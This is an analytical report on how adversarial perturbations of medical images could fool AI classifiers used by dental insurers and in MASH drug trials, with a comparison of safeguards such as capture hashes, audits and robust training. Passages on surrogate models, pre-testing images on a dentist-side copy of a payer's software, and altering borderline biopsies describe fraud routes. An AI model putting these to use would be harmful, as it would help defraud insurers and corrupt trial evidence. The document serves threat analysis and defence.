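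Several moderate obstacles can together make an attack unprofitable. Suppose a perturbation has a 57 percent chance of fooling the classifier, as on the 2018 moles, a 50 percent chance of surviving the payer's processing, and an 80 percent chance of passing the remaining checks. The insurer then pays about 23 percent of the altered claims, and the dentist who needed more than a quarter of them paid to break even loses money. The 50 and 80 percent figures are guesses, and slightly higher ones would make the scheme profitable.

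An attacker who lacks a good surrogate can instead learn from the target's replies, but a claims system gives few of them. Panebianco and colleagues' method needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, and the classifier returned a confidence score after each one. A payer normally reports only its decision and perhaps a reason, which may be no more specific than "other". Replies are also slow. For scale, CMS allows 72 hours for a reply to a request sent through the reviewing company's portal in WISeR, the Medicare pilot, although WISeR reviews documents rather than scans. At that pace, 8,125 requests sent one after another would take 67 years.

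### When the dentist can see a similar reading first

Dentistry is the one field where payers clearly use software to read X-rays, and that software may not be very well hidden, because some of the companies that sell it to insurers also sell image analysis to dentists.

The clearest example is Overjet, which MIT News describes as analyzing X-rays for both dentists and insurers. Slides by its chief dental officer, Dolan, in *Advancing Oral Health Across the Lifespan*, show a "Provider OS" and a "Payer OS" on a single AI platform. Overjet's sales page for dental chains, *Fewer Claim Denials. Faster Reimbursements. Starting at the X-Ray*, offers them "The same objective AI findings that 6 of 10 major insurers already use". In *AI for Dental Insurance Billing*, the company's marketing chief, Paganini (2025), says the software can estimate how likely a claim is to be approved. He also lists Food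 and Drug Administration clearances for detecting decay and for measuring bone level, which is what an insurer wants to know about a deep cleaning.

Overjet's ReviewPASS goes further by telling a dental office, while the patient is still in the chair, whether a claim will skip manual clinical review at a participating insurer. Overjet (2025) named MetLife, Humana and Guardian among its founding partners and expected at least five of the 20 largest US dental insurers to be testing the service by mid-2025. The service covers more than 300 procedures, including crowns, implants and deep cleanings. It never refuses a request, but it suggests documents that would support approval. Honest dentists and patients have good reason to want this, because the traditional way to get an answer in advance often takes weeks.

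Pearl also serves both sides. NVIDIA's *Tooth Tech* lists one Pearl product that helps practices find missed diagnoses and others that examine claims and screen for fraud. Pearl has a tool that checks a dentist's claims for accuracy, and it later promised another that would show practices how their claims fare by payer and procedure. Humata Health does something similar with documents. It reviews Medicare requests in Oklahoma and says that hundreds of hospitals use its technology to match their records to payers' policies.

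Overjet's dentist and insurer products probably share at least some of their image analysis, since it would be odd for a company to build two separate programs to measure the same bone. But its published descriptions do not prove that a dentist and an insurer use the same model. "The same findings" in its advertising could mean the same kinds of measurement, and the two products might run different versions. Pearl's product list gives even less detail about what is shared. Insurers also apply their own guidelines, so two of them could use identical measurements and still reach different decisions.

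If dentists and insurers do share a model, a dishonest dentist is much better off than the outsider in the laboratory tests. The dentist's copy immediately gives a reading with measurements, whereas a claim gives only a yes or no days later. A large practice would also collect thousands of these readings through routine work, which could help someone build a closer surrogate. Submitting thousands of nearly identical X-rays would be risky, since the vendor, which also sells to insurers, could notice.

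The dentist may not need a perturbation. In Finlayson's milder scenario, a doctor sends the most favorable of several genuine pictures, but can only guess which one would get the best result from the insurer's software. A dentist with a similar program could test the pictures on it before choosing which to send.

ReviewPASS could help an attacker even if the underlying models differ, because the office can learn from it in advance when no consultant will review the claim before payment. This would also help someone with a retouched or borrowed X-ray, but it matters most for perturbation, which almost any competent human review would defeat. The insurer can still audit the claim later, and a dentist who made many inquiries and went ahead only with those that passed would leave a suspicious record.

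### The test nobody has published

All the experiments in this section measure only the classifier's output. In the 1999 study by Tsang, Sweet and Wood, dental insurers received retouched X-rays and authorized treatment. No published study appears to have repeated this with perturbed X-rays and an insurer that uses image-reading software.

Such a test would need the insurer's consent and its normal submission route, including any compression and resizing it applies. Researchers could send X-rays of healthy teeth in unaltered, retouched and perturbed versions, with matching codes and notes. The unaltered versions are essential as a comparison, which the 1999 study seems to have lacked. One group of testers should know nothing about the insurer's model, and another should have the dentist's version of the same vendor's software. Neither group should send more claims than a real practice plausibly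 could. The main result would be the share of claims paid in each group, followed by the share that a later audit caught.

A vendor that sells to both dentists and insurers could do the easiest part of the testing on its own, by checking whether an X-ray altered to mislead its product for dentists also misleads its product for insurers.

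## Manipulating images to enter patients in clinical trials or change trial results

A company testing a drug needs patients who meet the trial's entry criteria and, later, evidence that the drug worked well enough for a regulator to allow its sale. Both a patient's entry and this evidence can depend on an image. The company paying for the trial (the sponsor), the hospitals and clinics that recruit patients (the sites), and the patients themselves therefore have a reason to alter images, even though no insurance claim is involved. They face stricter controls than a dentist billing an insurer, because people who design trials expect everyone involved to be biased.

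### How an image decides who joins and who has improved

Trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring, depend heavily on images. A pathologist examines slides of a small piece of the patient's liver and scores what they show. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a score that gives 0 to 3 points each for fat and inflammation, and 0 to 2 for ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells. Scarring has its own scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis. Many trials admit only patients who have at least 4 points in total, with at least one each for fat, inflammation and ballooning, and scarring within a set range.

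A patient with 2 points for fat, 1 for inflammation and none for ballooning therefore can't join. If the reader gives a point for a few ballooned cells, the patient qualifies. A one-point difference can also change whether the drug is judged to have worked, since a common goal is for scarring to improve by at least one stage. Cancer trials have similar thresholds. Under the usual rules, a patient counts as responding to treatment if the combined diameter of the measured tumors shrinks by at least 30 percent, so a fall from 100 millimeters to 71 would not count.

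The investigator at the site may read the image, but sponsors often send it to a central reader, a specialist who works for none of the sites and normally doesn't know which treatment the patient received. According to *More Signal, Less Noise* by PathAI, a Boston company that makes software for scoring biopsies, MASH trials typically use one central reader for enrollment. To assess results in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends two readers and a third to settle disagreements. Two pathologists agree on a score only 45 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the feature being scored.

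### The sponsor's version and the eligibility version

In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues imagine that the FDA requires a deep learning system to measure tumors on chest scans, so that trials run faster and more uniformly. The company running a trial perturbs the scans so that the software reports the result the company wants. They cite an estimate that a cancer drug's median revenue is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval, so the financial incentive to cheat is much larger than the fee for removing a mole.

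Finlayson and colleagues add that the manipulation would work even if the company later released the scans publicly. That seems too confident, because a radiologist who measured the released scans would get a different result than the software did. The company would avoid detection only if nobody measured the scans or if it had altered only borderline ones.

The *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues describes a more general version, in which a regulator asks for images or wearable device readings from before and after treatment, and trial staff add noise only to the later ones. Some staff would do this for money, while others might "adjust" a borderline result because they believed the product could save lives, much as some doctors misstate a diagnosis to get insurance to cover a patient.

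Finlayson and colleagues focus on trial results, but the same method could get a patient into a trial. A site or a patient would alter the screening image so that software finds enough disease for the patient to qualify. Sponsors commonly pay sites for each patient enrolled, and a patient may want the drug or the participation fee. The sponsor has little to gain from this, because patients with mild or no disease make a drug's effect harder to see.

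### Which AI readings regulators accept

European and US regulators now accept PathAI's AIM-NASH (since renamed AIM-MASH), an AI tool for reading MASH biopsies. EMA qualified it in early 2025, so its committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in later applications. That December, FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. Trial sponsors can use it to select patients and to measure results.

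In both jurisdictions, a pathologist must confirm the reading. EMA's terms call for a single central pathologist, who checks that the sample is usable and accepts or rejects each score. FDA makes pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation".

Accounts differ on how many pathologists FDA expects. A trade-press article, *FDA Qualifies First AI Drug Development Tool*, says that for trial results the tool must fit into the existing process of two pathologists and a tie-breaker, without replacing any of them. PathAI (2025) advertises that the tool lets a single pathologist score biopsies at enrollment and follow-up. The trade article is probably the better guide, because it is more specific about the American terms and PathAI has a commercial reason to emphasize the lighter requirement.

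The other public candidates are at earlier stages. Histoindex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes a machine-learning measurement of liver scarring, but a letter of intent only begins the qualification process. IntuitionLabs' *FDA ISTAND Program* (2026), a consultancy's guide to FDA's program for unconventional tools, counts three accepted AI submissions and no qualified ones as of November 2026. FDA (2025) has also accepted a proposal to use liver stiffness, measured with a scanning device, as a sign of whether a MASH drug works, but that measurement does not depend on AI. The future the preprint describes, in which machines make most of the decision about a billion-dollar drug, has therefore not arrived.

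### How much the pathologist's confirmation would catch

Under the European procedure, a pathologist whose view is within one point of the software's score records agreement and signs off the case. A gap of two points sends the slides to a second pathologist, and if the two still can't agree, the first pathologist's scores stand. This tolerance is sensible for unaltered slides, because pathologists often differ by a point without good reason, but someone manipulating the images may need to change a score by only one point. If a perturbation moved a patient's scarring from stage 3 to stage 2, a pathologist who would have chosen stage 3 could apparently still sign it off, and the patient would count as improved.

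A few extra one-stage differences would be hard to notice. EMA reports that in the main validation study, pathologists differed from the software by one stage in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two stages in less than 2 percent.

Adding more pathologists protects less against altered slides if they all see the same software score. When several pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same 79 slides, their inflammation scores agreed perfectly. Without it, agreement between pairs of pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That consistency is the main reason to use the tool, but if a slide has been altered, two readers and a tie-breaker could all repeat the same mistake.

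The pathologist could also notice the manipulation by comparing AIM-NASH's labels with the slide. AIM-NASH labels the tissue pixel by pixel, then computes the score from those labels, which the pathologist can display over the slide. A perturbation that made AIM-NASH miss scarring would probably leave a visible scar unlabeled. But pathologists can switch the display off, and in 40 to 50 percent of ratings they were neutral about whether it helped.

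### How people already bend entry criteria

The best evidence of distorted measurements comes from depression trials, where raters score an interview rather than an image. In *Unmasking Baseline Inflation In Clinical Trials*, Roy, Machizawa and colleagues (2025) describe the pressures behind baseline inflation, which means overstating patients' symptoms at trial entry. Sites have enrollment targets, investigators want to help patients get treatment, and patients want to qualify. Kott explains that raters who know the entry threshold may inflate scores, particularly for patients close to it.

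One depression trial compared scores from the sites' own raters with scores from centralized raters, who assessed the same patients without seeing the sites' scores. To enter the trial, patients needed a site score above 17 on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The central raters gave scores below 17 to 35 percent of the patients who met this threshold, so those patients would not have qualified under central rating. The site raters' scores were higher than the central raters' at the start of the trial but not at the end. As a result, patients on placebo seemed to improve by 7.5 points according to the sites, but by only 3.2 according to the central raters. The sites counted 28 percent of placebo patients as responders, twice the central raters' figure.

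Part of that gap would appear without bias. If a trial admits patients because one rater scored them high, a second rater will tend to score them lower, even if both are honest.

A 2023 conference study by Roy compared two types of trial. In trials that required a minimum score only at the first visit, the average score of 273 patients fell by 1.24 points before treatment began. In trials that required the minimum again at the second visit, the average for 5,052 patients rose by 0.05 points. The second threshold seems to have kept scores up, but the difference is small on a 60-point scale, and the trials may have differed in other ways. If the analysis left out patients who failed the second threshold, that alone would have raised the average.

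Inflated baseline scores may sometimes come from loose rating rather than an effort to get a particular patient into a trial. *Independent and Site-based Ratings of Symptom Severity in Pharmacogenetics Clinical Trials* (Negash, Dechairo and colleagues, 2022) compared site ratings with independent ones and found signs of inflated baseline scores at some sites. But most of these were not the sites where scores clustered around the entry cutoff, and the researchers concluded that bias toward inclusion was not evident.

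Trial participants also deceive researchers. Live Science's *Medical Research Subjects Who Lie Can Mess Up Study Results* describes a 2013 survey of 100 people who often joined trials. A quarter had exaggerated symptoms to get in, 14 percent had pretended to have a health problem, and more than 40 percent had been in two studies at once without telling the researchers. Stanford's Scope blog reports that 75 percent of a group of experienced participants, apparently the same one, had withheld information to avoid exclusion. They averaged 12 trials a year and had earned more than $20,000 from trials over their lifetimes, so they are not typical participants. In a review of 90 papers, the rate of deception among healthy participants ranged from 3 to 25 percent.

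These people lied about their symptoms, medical history and participation in other trials, which doesn't require tampering with an image. Emily Largent, a medical ethicist quoted by Penn Medicine, recommends that researchers rely on objective measures instead of what participants report. Scans and biopsies would then matter more, so people trying to cheat would have more reason to tamper with them. Stricter evidence requirements might have the same effect in insurance.

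A site may not need to manipulate images to get a borderline MASH patient into a trial. PathAI reports that when pathologists reread the first biopsies for the final analysis, they frequently find patients who should not have qualified. AIM-NASH doesn't entirely fix this. Pathologists using it were 9.3 percentage points better than unassisted pathologists at recognizing stage 2 or 3 scarring, but 8.6 points worse at ruling it out.

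### Five altered images in a trial of 200 patients

Suppose 100 patients receive a drug, 100 receive a placebo, and software alone determines from a final biopsy who has improved. With unaltered images, the software finds improvement in 30 patients on the drug and 20 on placebo. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten (p = 0.10). Regulators usually require a probability below one in twenty.

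The sponsor now picks five patients on the drug whose biopsies just miss the threshold, and perturbs the images of them. The count becomes 35 to 20, and the trial succeeds with p = 0.02. The table compares this with other attempts. All the counts are invented, and the p-values come from a standard chi-square test.

| What the sponsor does | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
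| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Alters 5 images, all from the drug group | 35 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Alters 10 images without knowing who got the drug (average result) | 34.7 | 25.3 | 0.15 |
| Alters 10 images and guesses the treatment correctly for 8 | 38 | 22 | 0.01 |
| Alters 5 images from the drug group, but a pathologist overrules 3 | 32 | 20 | 0.053 |

Blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the drug, does more than make the fraud difficult. It turns the fraud against the sponsor. If a cheat converts the same share *f* of the unimproved patients in each group, the gap between the groups becomes:

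(30 + 70*f*) − (20 + 80*f*) = 10 × (1 − *f*)

Altering images to make unimproved patients appear improved, without knowing who received the drug, shrinks the drug's apparent advantage on average because the placebo group has more unimproved patients. A sponsor who altered five of these patients' images at random would have about a 2 percent chance that all five came from the drug group. Altering screening images can't favor the drug either if the trial assigns treatments at random afterward.

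Blinding is often imperfect, however. Side effects or blood tests may reveal who is taking the drug, and in the fourth row, eight correct guesses out of ten are enough. In many cancer trials, doctors and patients know the treatment from the start, and only the central reader is blind. This protects against a reader who hopes the drug works, but not against someone who knows the treatment and alters a scan before the reader receives it.

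Central reading helps if the pathologist forms an independent opinion. In the last row, the pathologist overrules the scores for three of the five altered images, and the trial narrowly fails. The sponsor's other two alterations succeed because those images were already borderline. But if the pathologist accepts any score within one point, as the European procedure seems to allow, all five scores may stand.

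Five extra responders would not be noticeable from the response rate alone, because human readers already disagree about who improved. In a phase 2 trial of the MASH drug resmetirom, included in EMA's opinion, one reader found that 56 percent of patients on the drug had improved, and another found 42 percent on the same endpoint. AIM-NASH found 41 percent. All three readings favored the drug over placebo.

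### Whether this is more plausible than insurance fraud

A sponsor would have much more to gain than a dentist and would need to alter far fewer images. It could also build a surrogate model more easily, since a large drug company may have thousands of scored biopsies from earlier trials.

The main obstacle is getting access to the image. A dentist makes the X-ray and sends it to the insurer, but in a MASH trial, an accredited laboratory scans the slides on an approved scanner and uploads them. A site that supplies only tissue therefore never handles the file that the software reads, though it could substitute the image by sending another patient's tissue. A patient has even less access. The sponsor has more, because PathAI's platform gives access to sponsors, data managers and laboratories, with different permissions for each role. Even so, the sponsor would probably need help from someone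 who can change a file before the software scores it, and from someone who knows the treatment assignments.

Someone who alters slide images could also be caught if an inspector rescans the original glass slides. When PathAI rescanned slides on different days, the scores matched at least 92 percent of the time. If an inspector rescanned five altered slides and all five scores changed, chance would be an unlikely explanation. This check isn't possible for digital dental X-rays, which have no physical original.

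Lungren argued that fraudulent providers have easier options than tampering with images, and so do sponsors who want to improve a trial's result. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* reports that WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of a drug combination for MASH patients with cirrhosis, missed its main goal when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand but would have met it with AI-assisted scoring. The new scoring may be more accurate, and nothing suggests any wrongdoing. But a sponsor who could choose a scoring method after seeing the results would rarely need to alter the images. Trial plans that fix the method in advance remove that option, which would make tampering with images somewhat more attractive.

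For now, the trial scenario is less plausible than the dental one. A MASH trial meets the first of the six conditions for the mole scenario, because a model reads the image, and the third, because the sponsor gains from a particular answer. It at least partly fails the second, because a pathologist has to confirm each reading, whereas some dental claims are probably paid with no human check. Manipulating images to get patients into trials is even less plausible. People who cheat to get into trials do so by making false statements, and those with the strongest motive seldom control the image file.

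The most plausible case is a small company with a single drug, a trial result just short of success, and staff who know which treatment each patient received. If regulators ever let software score such a trial without a pathologist, the company would have a stronger motive to perturb images than any dentist would, because a few images could decide whether the drug reaches the market.

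## Safeguards and what each one would stop

A safeguard that works at one stage can miss fraud at another, and the known image frauds happened at different stages. Scott Charmoli broke patients' teeth before X-raying them, while the technician in Wuxi moved finished scans from one patient's file to another's. Someone using a perturbation would also act after the image was made, but would change its contents.

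### A hash made at capture

In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a "fingerprint" of each image as soon as the camera or scanner creates it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 256 binary digits. Changing a single pixel by the smallest possible step gives a completely different number, and cryptographers design such methods so that nobody can practically find a second file with the same one. For a dental X-ray, the check could work like this:

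1. The sensor records the X-ray, and the device immediately calculates the file's hash.
2. The device sends the hash, the patient's identity, the time and its own serial number to a store that the dentist cannot change.
3. The dentist submits the X-ray with the claim.
4. The insurer calculates the hash of the file it has received.
5. The insurer compares the two hashes. If they match, the file is the one the device created. If they differ, something has changed it.

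If a dentist perturbs or retouches the X-ray after step 2, it will fail the hash check in step 5, however small the change. A generated X-ray will also fail, because no device has stored a hash for it. Another patient's unaltered X-ray would pass the hash check, so the identity recorded in step 2 must also match the claim.

Comparing hashes would not detect a patch on a camera lens. The camera records the pattern as part of the scene, so the stored hash covers the patched picture and the hashes match. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their preprint. The hashes would also match if a dermatologist photographed a print of somebody else's melanoma, or if a dentist broke a tooth before X-raying it. In the dentist's case, the recorded time might help, since an X-ray taken 40 minutes into an appointment is a suspicious "before" picture, but someone would have to compare that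 time with the appointment records.

A digital signature adds proof of origin. The device signs the hash with a secret key, and the insurer checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature can be sent with the file, but anyone who extracts the secret key can sign fakes.

The biggest practical problem with checking hashes is that honest changes also cause mismatches. *Fraudulent use of digital radiography*, a review in the *Journal of Endodontics*, notes that dental software lets users adjust brightness, contrast and sharpness to improve diagnosis. Saving the adjusted image changes its hash, as does taking a screenshot, which is how many dental offices submit X-rays. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 X-rays, of which dentists have innocently adjusted or re-saved 3,000 and fraudulently perturbed 20. It will find 3,020 mismatches, and fewer than 1 percent of them will be fraud.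 When a hash doesn't match, the insurer would do better to ask for the original file than to accuse the dentist.

Installing the system would also be slow. As an example of how hard hospital software is to change, the preprint by Finlayson and colleagues cites the move to a newer set of diagnosis codes, which cost major health centers up to $20 million each.

### Sending the image straight to an independent reader

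The preprint's other proposal is to have a third party process the raw images, so that neither the provider nor the payer can tamper with them. The X-ray would go directly from the sensor to the third party, which would send its reading to both the dentist and the insurer. Unlike a hash check that only the insurer controls, this also protects against an insurer adding noise to a patient's retinal photograph to avoid paying for an operation.

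Independent reading fails in the preprint's lens scenario because the eye clinic already sends its photographs to an outside company, and the patch fools that company's software. It also fails if a volunteer with real gum disease sits for the X-ray under another patient's name.

How well this safeguard works depends largely on whether the independent reader is a program or a person. A specialist would see the patch and would usually read a perturbed image correctly. The cost of a specialist is easier to justify in a drug trial with a few hundred patients than for routine dental claims.

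### Matching against earlier images

A payer can look for copied images most simply by comparing hashes. This finds exact copies with little computation but misses a copy that has been cropped by even one pixel. Finding near copies, or checking that an image shows the right patient, requires software that compares visible features, such as the outlines of teeth and fillings.

That kind of matching can also reveal some perturbations. If the payer has the original X-ray and receives a version that looks identical but has a different hash, it knows the file has changed. Without the original, this check can't detect a perturbed image. An earlier X-ray might also show that a broken tooth was recently sound, but the tooth could have broken since then, so this would justify questioning the claim but not denying it.

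Matching can find more copied images in a larger archive, but it also produces more false matches. If software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, comparing each new image with 440 million others would produce an average of 0.44 false matches per image. A large payer would have to narrow the search, for example by body part and hospital, and have people check the matches. An American insurer, however, normally sees only its own claims, so it could miss an X-ray copied from a patient with a different insurer.

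### Random human audits of approved claims

A payer can also have a specialist examine the images and records for a random sample of approved claims. The sample has to include claims that the software did not flag, because any claim with a successful perturbation would be among them.

If the payer audits a share *r* of approved claims, the chance of picking at least one of a provider's *n* false claims is:

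1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of claims are audited, a dentist who files 50 false claims has a 64 percent chance of having at least one audited. With 200 false claims, the chance is 98 percent. Auditing is therefore a weak defense against a single false claim but a strong one against the repeated fraud that would make perturbation software worth buying.

Borderline cases remain the weak point, but the payer can partly address them by tracking how often specialists disagree with the software on each dentist's borderline X-rays. If the rate is 10 percent for most dentists but 45 percent for one, that dentist deserves a closer look. The specialists should record their own readings before they see the software's.

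### Training the model to resist perturbations

Developers can attack their own classifier while they train it. In each round, they compute the most damaging small change to each training image, then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway. In the notation used earlier for the attack, with δ for the change, they look for the model that solves:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

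The inner part is the attacker's best move within the limit ε, and the outer part is the developer's response. The training doesn't cover changes larger than ε, so it does little against a visible patch. It also does nothing about an image of the wrong patient.

It can also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues found high accuracy combined with strong resistance to attack only on small datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A year later they still called the combination an open problem. Later work on medical images, such as that of Han and colleagues, is more encouraging, but a payer should still measure how much accuracy it loses.

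In a hypothetical example, an ordinary classifier misreads 5 percent of unaltered images and 70 percent of perturbed ones, while a resistant classifier misreads 8 percent and 20 percent. If all errors count equally, the resistant classifier is better only when more than about 5.7 percent of images are perturbed, and no payer has reported finding a perturbed image.

### The safeguards compared

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended and that no person reads the image unless the row mentions one.

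| Safeguard | Copied | Edited | Generated | Physically staged | Perturbed | Patch on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature at capture | If it includes the patient's identity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Direct to independent software | Yes, unless someone gives a false name at capture | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Direct to independent specialist | Yes, with the same exception | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
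| Matching against earlier images | If the source is in the archive | If the original is in the archive | If earlier images show different anatomy | Sometimes raises a question | If the original is in the archive | No |
| Random human audit | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if auditors contact patients | Usually, except borderline cases | Usually |
| Resistant model | No | No | No | No | Partly | Little |

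### What payers have adopted by 2026

China has gone furthest in collecting the images. Its National Healthcare Security Administration (NHSA), which runs public medical insurance, is building what it calls an imaging cloud. Fu Chaoqi, an official at the NHSA's data center, argues in *一张CT背后的“5元钱变革”* (2026) that the insurance fund is entitled to the image as proof for every scan it pays for. Under a pricing rule from late 2024, a public hospital that doesn't provide a qualifying upload service must charge 5 yuan (about $0.70) less for a radiological examination.

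By the end of June 2026, hospitals across the country had sent index records for nearly 440 million images to the NHSA, according to Zhang Jiaxing (2026), in *国家医保局：推动共享，医疗影像“唯一身份证”汇聚超4亿条*. Each record gives an image a unique identity and links it to a patient. The records don't include the images themselves, and only five provinces had finished buying the central storage that large-scale matching would need.

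According to Beijing Daily's *全国统一医保影像云规范发布* (2026), the NHSA's June 2026 specification bars hospitals from submitting images of dummies, test phantoms, animals or plants, and from splicing together images from different patients, dates or institutions as one examination. The body part in the image must match the report and the claim. Hospitals must upload the image within 24 hours of issuing the report. This deadline is useful, but it leaves time to alter a file before the archive receives it. A hash made at capture would expose such a change.

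The NHSA has also looked for software to enforce such rules. In 2026 it held a contest for AI that reads medical images. The contest announcement, *全国医保影像 AI 识图大赛公告* (2026), required entries to pass two basic tests before advancing. They had to distinguish real human bodies from dummies and nonhuman images, and to identify duplicated and spliced images, but the tests did not cover perturbed images. India's insurance scheme similarly asked developers to detect forged documents.

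One finalist team's tool marks suspected duplicates and splices for a human reviewer. A team member told Xinhua that it gives "clues, not conclusions" (*让算法从赛场走向诊室*, 2026). Another contestant described adding noise to the training images so that the model would cope with different hospitals and scanners. That is sensible, but a model can resist random noise much more easily than a pattern computed to cause an error.

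Fu's account presents the program as a way to obtain proof for payments and share scans between hospitals. It doesn't mention the Wuxi case, although the pricing rule came only a month or two after the official findings there. The pricing rule would not have covered the copied images in Wuxi, because they were ultrasounds from a private hospital. The June specification seems to apply more widely. Officials say that analyzing the stored images can identify misuse, but they have not said how many copied scans this has caught.

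China also uses random inspections, though not quite the kind in the table. The Shanghai insurance bureau's *2026 年上海市医疗保障局随机抽查计划* uses a lottery to choose 34 medical institutions from a pool of about 170. The bureau assembles the pool from tips, data screening and self-inspection results. An institution that stayed in the pool for five years would have a 67 percent chance of at least one inspection, but a hospital whose false claims looked normal might never enter the pool. Staffing also limits inspections. A hospital vice president told Yicai, in *技术已至，支付渐近* (2026), that insurance oversight had relied on manual spot checks by too few people.

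Standards exist for proving where an image came from, but payers don't seem to require them. DICOM, the usual format for medical scans, includes optional digital signatures. China has had a voluntary standard for signing electronic medical documents, *医学电子文档数字签名技术标准* (2024), since April 2025, though its statement of scope does not mention image files. Beijing's new transmission standard requires hospitals to verify their identity with a key and encrypt what they send, according to Beijing Daily's *医学影像数据共享新规发布* (2026). That protects an image on its way to the archive, but it doesn't stop a hospital from sending a scan that was perturbed beforehand. Published descriptions of the American dental systems and of WISeR mention no requirement for a hash or signature created when the image is captured.

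In American dentistry, the clearest progress is in finding copies, with tools such as Pearl's search for identical X-rays.

### How fraud law changes the calculation

Keeping original photographs makes fraud easier to prove as well as easier to find. Investigators who have the original can subtract it from the submitted photograph to isolate the perturbation, then show that adding the perturbation changes the classifier's answer. A dermatologist accused of exaggerating a diagnosis can say that the mole looked worrying, but a computed perturbation is much harder to explain because it has almost no chance of arising by accident and serves no medical purpose. Without the original, investigators may have only a normal-looking photograph and a wrong answer, and classifiers also give wrong answers on unaltered photographs.

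Prosecutors would still have to show who altered the image and what that person knew. A dentist might blame an employee or a program sold as an image enhancer. The False Claims Act also requires a false claim, so a perturbed photograph of a mole that did need removal would make a harder case. American courts apparently have not had to decide these questions.

A chosen camera angle is poor evidence of intent, and Finlayson and colleagues place it in an ethical gray zone. Investigators would have stronger evidence if they found software on the dermatologist's computer that had tested 500 angles against a copy of the classifier, but they could not get that evidence from the photograph.

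The earlier profit calculation used a single penalty for discovery. It is more realistic to separate repayment from the punishment for proven fraud:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × (repayment + chance of proving intent × punishment)

Someone who understands the law might prefer a less effective trick that is easier to excuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of discovery is 1 percent, discovery means repaying $1,000, and proof of intent adds a punishment worth $40,000. If investigators who discover a perturbation can prove intent 90 percent of the time, the expected penalty is $370 a claim. For a favorable camera angle, where they can prove intent 5 percent of the time, it is $30. If stored hashes raised the chance of discovering a perturbation to 5 percent, the expected penalty for using one would be $1,850, more than the $1,000 payment in the earlier example.

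Chinese law punishes false medical evidence severely. Arnold & Porter describe a 12-year sentence for the head of a public health care institution who told staff to falsify diagnostic test reports. Since April 2026, the authorities have had to refer certain kinds of insurance fraud to the police, according to Hogan Lovells' *China's medical insurance enforcement in 2026*. Prosecutors can also use evidence other than the images. In a case against a Datong nursing home, described in *涉职业骗保、回流药等，典型案例揭医保骗保犯罪真相* (2026), they used payment data, bank records, false medical records and testimony.

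### The 2019 dispute over when to act

Finlayson and colleagues used the "procrastination principle" to discuss when to act against adversarial attacks. Under this principle, the early internet's designers often left problems for users to solve later, which kept the network simple and flexible. Acting early might make systems more resilient, but it might also commit regulators to the wrong threat model and slow useful technology. Finlayson and colleagues opposed holding back every vulnerable algorithm, because patients could benefit from the software and fully resistant algorithms were not close. They favored smaller steps, such as adding hashing to rules like those that already govern American clinical laboratories.

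Slee treats this as a recommendation to procrastinate, which is a little unfair because the proposal included hashing for the short term. His argument about cost is stronger. If a payer installs a classifier now and leaves the controls for later, the software looks cheaper than it is, because the payer has also committed itself to future costs of unknown size. This biases the comparison between doctors and software in the vendor's favor.

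If a specialist charges $20 to read an image and software costs $1, the software seems to save 95 percent. Auditing 5 percent of the images adds $1 per image, and storage and appeals might add another $1, so the saving falls to 85 percent. That is still attractive, but if the payer has to audit half the images, the saving falls to 40 percent. Fu estimates that storing all of China's medical images costs 5 billion yuan or more a year, about $700 million.

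Events so far have supported Finlayson and colleagues' caution about rules. If models had been required in 2019 to resist perturbations, the requirement would have addressed a type of fraud that nobody has yet found, while people went on copying scans. But that is no reason to postpone audits, which don't depend on correctly guessing how people will commit fraud.

Slee also objects to hashing itself, arguing that it would block workarounds, reduce doctors to supervised data entry and weaken their resistance to insurers that want to pay less. This seems overstated for hashing alone. A dermatologist could still take another photograph, choose the angle, explain the case in the notes and appeal. Most of the workarounds that doctors admit to involve codes and words, which an image hash does not affect. The objection becomes serious if the payer accepts only the classifier's reading of the unaltered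 photograph, because a doctor who knows the reading is wrong then has no legitimate way to correct it. A payer that introduces hashing should therefore also offer a prompt appeal to a person.

Hashing mainly guards against manipulation by providers. If an independent party held the hashes, hospitals could use them to show that an insurer had altered an image, but not that it had set its approval threshold unreasonably high. Slee quotes a suggestion that some insurers routinely deny covered services and approve them on appeal, knowing that many patients and doctors will not have time to appeal. Random audits could address this if they included denials and someone other than the insurer carried them out.

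### Which safeguards are worth having anyway

Matching duplicate images and checking each claim against the machine's log would both be worthwhile even if nobody perturbed an image. Copying is common, and copies are easy to find once the images are in one place. In the Jiangxi case, checking claims against the log produced evidence of false billing without anyone having to interpret an image.

Hashing has some value against ordinary retouching, particularly since people are bad at spotting it, but the case for hashing depends on the setting. A hospital system that already sends its scans to a central archive could add hashes fairly cheaply. Insurers that receive screenshots from thousands of small dental offices could start by requiring and keeping the original files. Training models to resist perturbations can wait for evidence of attacks, unless a payer finds that it barely reduces accuracy.

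If a payer can afford only one safeguard, it should choose random human audits. They are slow and imperfect, but they have some chance of catching each kind of fraud in the table, and they would also reveal ordinary software errors.
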